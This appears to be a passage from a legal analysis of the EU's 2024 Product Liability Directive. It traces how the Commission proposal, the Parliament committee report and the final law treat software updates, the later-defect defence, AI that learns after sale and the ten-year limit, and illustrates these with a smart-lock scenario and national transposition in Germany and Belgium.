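The exclusion is worst for a person harmed by a bug in a volunteer's software. The victim can still sue under national law, but would normally have to prove that the volunteer was at fault. The open code makes the bug easier to find, but a bug does not prove negligence. The volunteer may also live abroad, use a pseudonym or have no money. No-fault liability would then have been worth little, so the victim loses less from the exclusion than it first appears. A victim loses more when the supplier is a wealthy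 non-profit foundation, which could afford to pay but is also "in principle" outside the directive.

Public policy could fill the gap without making volunteers pay. The compensation schemes the committees proposed in Amendment 84 were also meant for people with no liable party to sue. Article 8(5) of the 2024 directive keeps these schemes and no longer rules out public money. But they are optional, and the article refers to damage from "defective products", so a government could argue that it does not cover software outside the directive's scope. Member states could probably still set up a scheme for such software under their own law, since the directive's ban on diverging national rules applies only within its scope.

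## Updates and later defects in the proposal, the report and the law

Software covered by the 2024 directive can change long after its sale. This complicates the later-defect defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market.

The defence makes sense for a ladder, because the manufacturer has no influence over it once it leaves the factory and should not have to pay if a rung later rots in a damp shed. But a company that makes smart locks can change their software over the internet for years after selling them. If a bad update makes a lock jam in its fifth year, the company caused the defect, even though the lock was safe when the company sold it.

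The Commission's proposal, the committee report and the directive all keep the defence but withdraw it for software that the manufacturer still controls. They differ on what control means, how long it lasts and when the victim's time to sue runs out. Arimont and Botoş did not discuss updates in their explanatory statement.

### When the defence fails

Under Article 11(2) of the directive that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a company cannot use the defence if the defect is due to any of the following and lies within the manufacturer's control:

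- a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification of the product

The Commission proposed the first three, and the negotiators added the fourth. A company that loses the defence is not automatically liable, because the injured person still has to prove her case.

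In Recital 50's example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If a defect in the app causes damage, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer, even if the defect arose after the sale.

The exception for missing updates can apply even when nobody has changed the software. A lock's encryption may be secure when the lock is sold, for example, but attackers may learn to break it six years later. Recital 51 focuses on cybersecurity weaknesses like this, but the article covers any update necessary for safety, so it could also apply to an electric bicycle whose charging software has to change as the battery ages.

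In Amendment 100 of their report, the European Parliament's committees also added a condition to the defence itself. A company could not use the defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update "as required by Union or national law". This overlapped with the list of exceptions, which covered missing updates whether or not another law required them. The negotiators dropped the extra condition.

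Recital 51 states explicitly that the directive does not create a duty to supply updates. The owner of a smart lock cannot use the directive to demand a patch, or to claim compensation merely because no patch arrived. Any such duty has to come from other laws. But a company that leaves a dangerous flaw unfixed may have to pay for the injuries that result, which gives it a financial reason to fix it.

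### Control after the sale

The Commission defined control as the manufacturer authorising another company to supply a component or update, or authorising a modification. Read literally, this left out updates that the manufacturer supplies itself. Amendment 54 covered these by adding whatever the manufacturer "performs". But the committees counted another company's update as within the manufacturer's control only if the manufacturer had "explicitly" authorised or consented to that "specific" update. A lock company that had given a contractor general permission to maintain its software could have argued that it never approved the faulty update.

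The final definition omits "explicitly" and "specific". It also adds a second test, under which a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through somebody else. In the committees' Amendment 16, control continued after the sale only to the extent that the manufacturer "decides to supply" updates or allows others to do so.

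The difference between ability and decision matters most for missing updates. Under the committees' wording, a company that stopped updating its locks could argue that it had given up control and so wasn't responsible for the missing patch. The law's ability test largely removes that argument, so the law is tougher on manufacturers here than the report Arimont co-signed.

It is less clear when a company stops being able to supply updates. A company that shuts down its update servers may say it no longer can, and a claimant would reply that it could switch them on again. A company could also avoid the problem by selling locks that nobody can update, but a court might find that a connected lock with no means of repair was defective from the start.

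Manufacturers did gain protection against liability for other companies' services. The Commission had treated a service as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer recommended it. Amendment 15 replaced "recommends" with "authorises". Under Recital 18 of the directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or recommending certain brands. If an owner links the lock to a voice assistant that the lock company never approved, the company is not liable for the assistant's defects.

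Control also affects whether the product is defective. Courts judge its safety as of the time of sale or, if the manufacturer kept control, the time when that control ended. A lock that was safe enough in 2027 may therefore fall short in 2033 if the manufacturer still controls it. A new update does not by itself prove that the previous version was defective, so companies can release patches without automatically admitting a defect.

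### Expected lifespan and undiscoverable defects

In Amendments 103 and 104 the committees limited the exceptions for software and for missing updates to the product's "reasonably expected lifespan". This would mainly have helped makers of short-lived devices. If people expected a fitness tracker to last four years and a missing patch made its battery overheat in the sixth year, the manufacturer could have used the later-defect defence again.

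Companies argue for such a limit because maintaining old software costs money every year, even for models that few people still use. But a product's lifespan is hard to fix in advance, and the owner of a tracker that still works has no reason to think its lifespan has ended. The directive does not include the limit among its exceptions. Instead, recital 30 mentions expected lifespan as one factor in how much safety the public can expect. A court could still decide that nobody is entitled to patches for a cheap tracker in its sixth year, but the victim can argue otherwise.

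A company has a separate defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. In all three texts, the defence can extend to the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. Amendment 102 added the date of the last update as a reference point. A company that issued its last update in 2031 could then have argued that a discovery made in 2032 came too late to count, which would again have rewarded it for ending updates.

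The negotiators removed the reference to the last update. The article still refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer might try to rely on the earlier date alone. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a manufacturer able to send updates must keep up with research. Member states may abolish this defence for specific categories of products if they can justify it in the public interest, and they may keep existing rules that exclude it.

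### AI that learns after the sale

An AI system that learns from use may change without an update. The Commission's proposal already required courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. In Amendment 74, the committees rephrased this as an ability to acquire "new features or knowledge". The directive covers both learning and new features.

Recital 32 of the directive also contains a sentence that appears in neither earlier text. If a manufacturer builds a product that can start to act in unforeseen ways, it "should remain liable" for the resulting harm. Recital 50 names machine-learning algorithms among the software for which a manufacturer stays liable after the sale. If a care robot learns to lift patients faster and drops one, its manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the robot lifted slowly on delivery.

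The manufacturer might argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect, since no factory test would have revealed what the robot later learned. The patient's lawyer would reply that the defect was a design that let the robot change its lifting speed without a safe limit, and that any engineer could have seen this. Recital 32 supports the lawyer's argument, but the defence is in an article. Courts will have to decide how far the defence applies to learning systems.

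### Owners who do not install updates

The committees' amendments treated owners who had not installed an update in two different ways. Under Amendment 40, to a recital, a manufacturer that had supplied the update would not be liable for its absence if someone with the owner's technical skills could reasonably be expected to install it. Amendment 107, to an article, let courts reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person had not installed an update, whatever their skills. A court could therefore have refused compensation under the article to an 85-year-old who did not understand the message on her phone, even though the manufacturer could still have been liable under the recital.

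The directive no longer mentions updates in the article on the victim's own fault. Under recital 55, a court may reduce or refuse compensation where the injured person "negligently failed" to install an update, so the 85-year-old can argue that she was not negligent. Recital 51 is less favourable to her because it removes liability for missing updates where the owner does not install what the manufacturer supplied, and the committees' wording about skill has been dropped.

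Other people's fault does not count against the victim. If a burglar exploits a flaw in a lock, the burglar's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A guest's compensation should also not be reduced because the host ignored a patch, unless the guest was responsible for the host.

### Modifications by outsiders

Under the directive, a third party who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only after supplying it on the market or putting it into service. The Commission had left the meaning of "substantial" to product safety law. Amendment 66 added a test for cases where safety law sets no threshold, and the directive uses almost the same words. Under this test, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the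 existing one or increase the risk.

A firm that buys used locks, installs its own software so that they open by face recognition, and resells them would probably meet this test. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not affect, such as the bolt. An owner who reprograms her own lock does not become a manufacturer, because she does not supply it to anyone. A locksmith who carries out an ordinary repair does not become a manufacturer either.

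The committees also wanted to protect people who update products their manufacturers have abandoned. In Amendment 29 they wrote that such updates keep products in use and that the directive should not affect them disproportionately. The final recital omits this. A small firm that patches abandoned locks is still safe if its patches fall short of a substantial modification, but it cannot cite such a sentence from the directive in court.

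### The ten-year limit

A victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation under the directive ends ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market, unless she has already started proceedings. For injuries that emerge slowly, the limit is 25 years.

The Commission's proposal restarted the ten-year liability period only after a substantial modification. In Amendment 109, the committees added two later starting points: the last update that caused the damage and the date by which an update "should have been made available" to meet safety law. But they also wrote in the same paragraph that an update that is not a substantial modification "shall not trigger or restart" the period.

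These sentences conflict for an ordinary faulty update, because the first restarts the ten-year period from the update and the last gives the update no effect. The committees may have meant that only harmful updates extend the period. That would be sensible, but the last sentence makes no exception for them. If it prevails, the words about faulty updates are redundant, because the paragraph already covered substantial modifications. Missing updates do not raise this conflict, because the last sentence covers only updates that were actually released. A company could then have faced claims for longer after failing to provide an update than after releasing a faulty one.

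The directive drops both additional starting points. Under Article 17, the period runs from when the product is placed on the market or, after a substantial modification, from when the modified product is supplied. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and under Recital 40 the new period then starts when the change is made. That date may be hard to determine if a system has changed slightly every day. Under Recital 58, updates that are not substantial modifications do not affect the period for the original product.

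The exceptions to the later-defect defence therefore lose value as a product ages. If the company sends a faulty update in the product's first year, a victim has nine years to sue, but only months if the update comes near the end of the tenth. A claimant could argue that the update is software, and so a separate product with its own ten-year period. Recital 58 does not rule this out, since it refers only to the original product. But the argument would defeat much of the recital's purpose, and a court may well reject it.

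### A smart lock from 2027 to 2038

A manufacturer supplies a smart lock to a shop on 11 January 2027, and a woman buys it that week. The new rules apply because the manufacturer first supplied this lock after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer had delivered it in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, even though she bought it in January.

On 3 March 2031 the company sends out an update that makes the lock jam when its battery is low. She cannot get out of her flat, climbs through a window and breaks her wrist. The company proves that the lock worked perfectly in 2027, but this is no defence under the proposal, the report or the law, because the defect came from the company's own update.

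In May 2033 researchers publish a way to open the lock by radio. The company could send a patch but does not. In September an intruder uses the method to enter and injures her. The later-defect defence fails whether the flaw was in the original software, because the defect then existed at the sale, or the encryption was sound in 2027 and became weak later, because a necessary update was then missing. Under the committee report, a court that put the lock's expected lifespan at five years might have allowed the defence in the second case. She can claim for her injuries and for a door that the intruder smashed, but probably not for stolen jewellery, since the directive covers damaged or destroyed property.

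The result changes if the company released a patch in June 2033 and she dismissed the reminders all summer, because no update was then missing. If the encryption became weak only after the sale, the company has a good chance of avoiding liability. If the flaw dates from 2027, the company remains liable, but a court may reduce or refuse her compensation because she was negligent.

In November 2037 the lock jams again because of the 2031 update, and she breaks her other wrist. She sues in February 2038. Whether she is in time depends on when the ten-year period ends. The table shows when it ends for her claim and for claims with other causes.

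| Cause of the injury | End of the period under the committee report | End under the 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Defect present at the sale | 11 January 2037 | 11 January 2037 |
| Ordinary update of 3 March 2031 | January 2037 or March 2041, depending on which sentence prevails | 11 January 2037 |
| Update of 3 March 2031 that substantially modified the lock | 3 March 2041 | 3 March 2041 |
| Missing patch that safety law required by 1 June 2033 | 1 June 2043 | 11 January 2037 |

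Under the directive, her right expired ten months before she was hurt, unless the update was a substantial modification. A jammed lock is a new hazard, but she would also have to show that the update changed the lock's performance, purpose or type. She can still sue under national rules on contract or fault, if their time limits allow it.

### National law in Germany and Belgium

Member states must write the directive's rules into national law by 9 December 2026. They cannot add a lifespan limit or lengthen the ten-year period, because Article 3 forbids stricter or looser rules except where the directive permits them.

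Germany is replacing its 1989 product liability act. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government's bill, reached the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, on 25 February. According to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the first reading followed on 4 March, and the bill was to cover products placed on the market from 9 December. The German wording includes 9 December itself, which the EU text omits because it applies the new directive to products placed on the market after that date and the old one to products placed on the market before it.

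The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked for the act to state that installing, maintaining or repairing a product does not normally make a business a manufacturer. It made this request in its opinion of 30 January, available on the Bundestag's document server. The government's explanatory notes already made a similar point about repairs, citing Recital 39, but the Bundesrat thought this insufficient because injured consumers are likely to turn first to the local tradesman.

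Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the Bundestag would hold its final vote on 8 October. The Bundestag passed the law that week, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release published on 9 October.

Belgium, Arimont's own country, has the same deadline, but it is unconfirmed whether it has adopted the necessary law. If a member state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of the national law allows, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. If Belgium is late, a Belgian buyer of the smart lock could face a dispute over whether the old national rules cover software updates.
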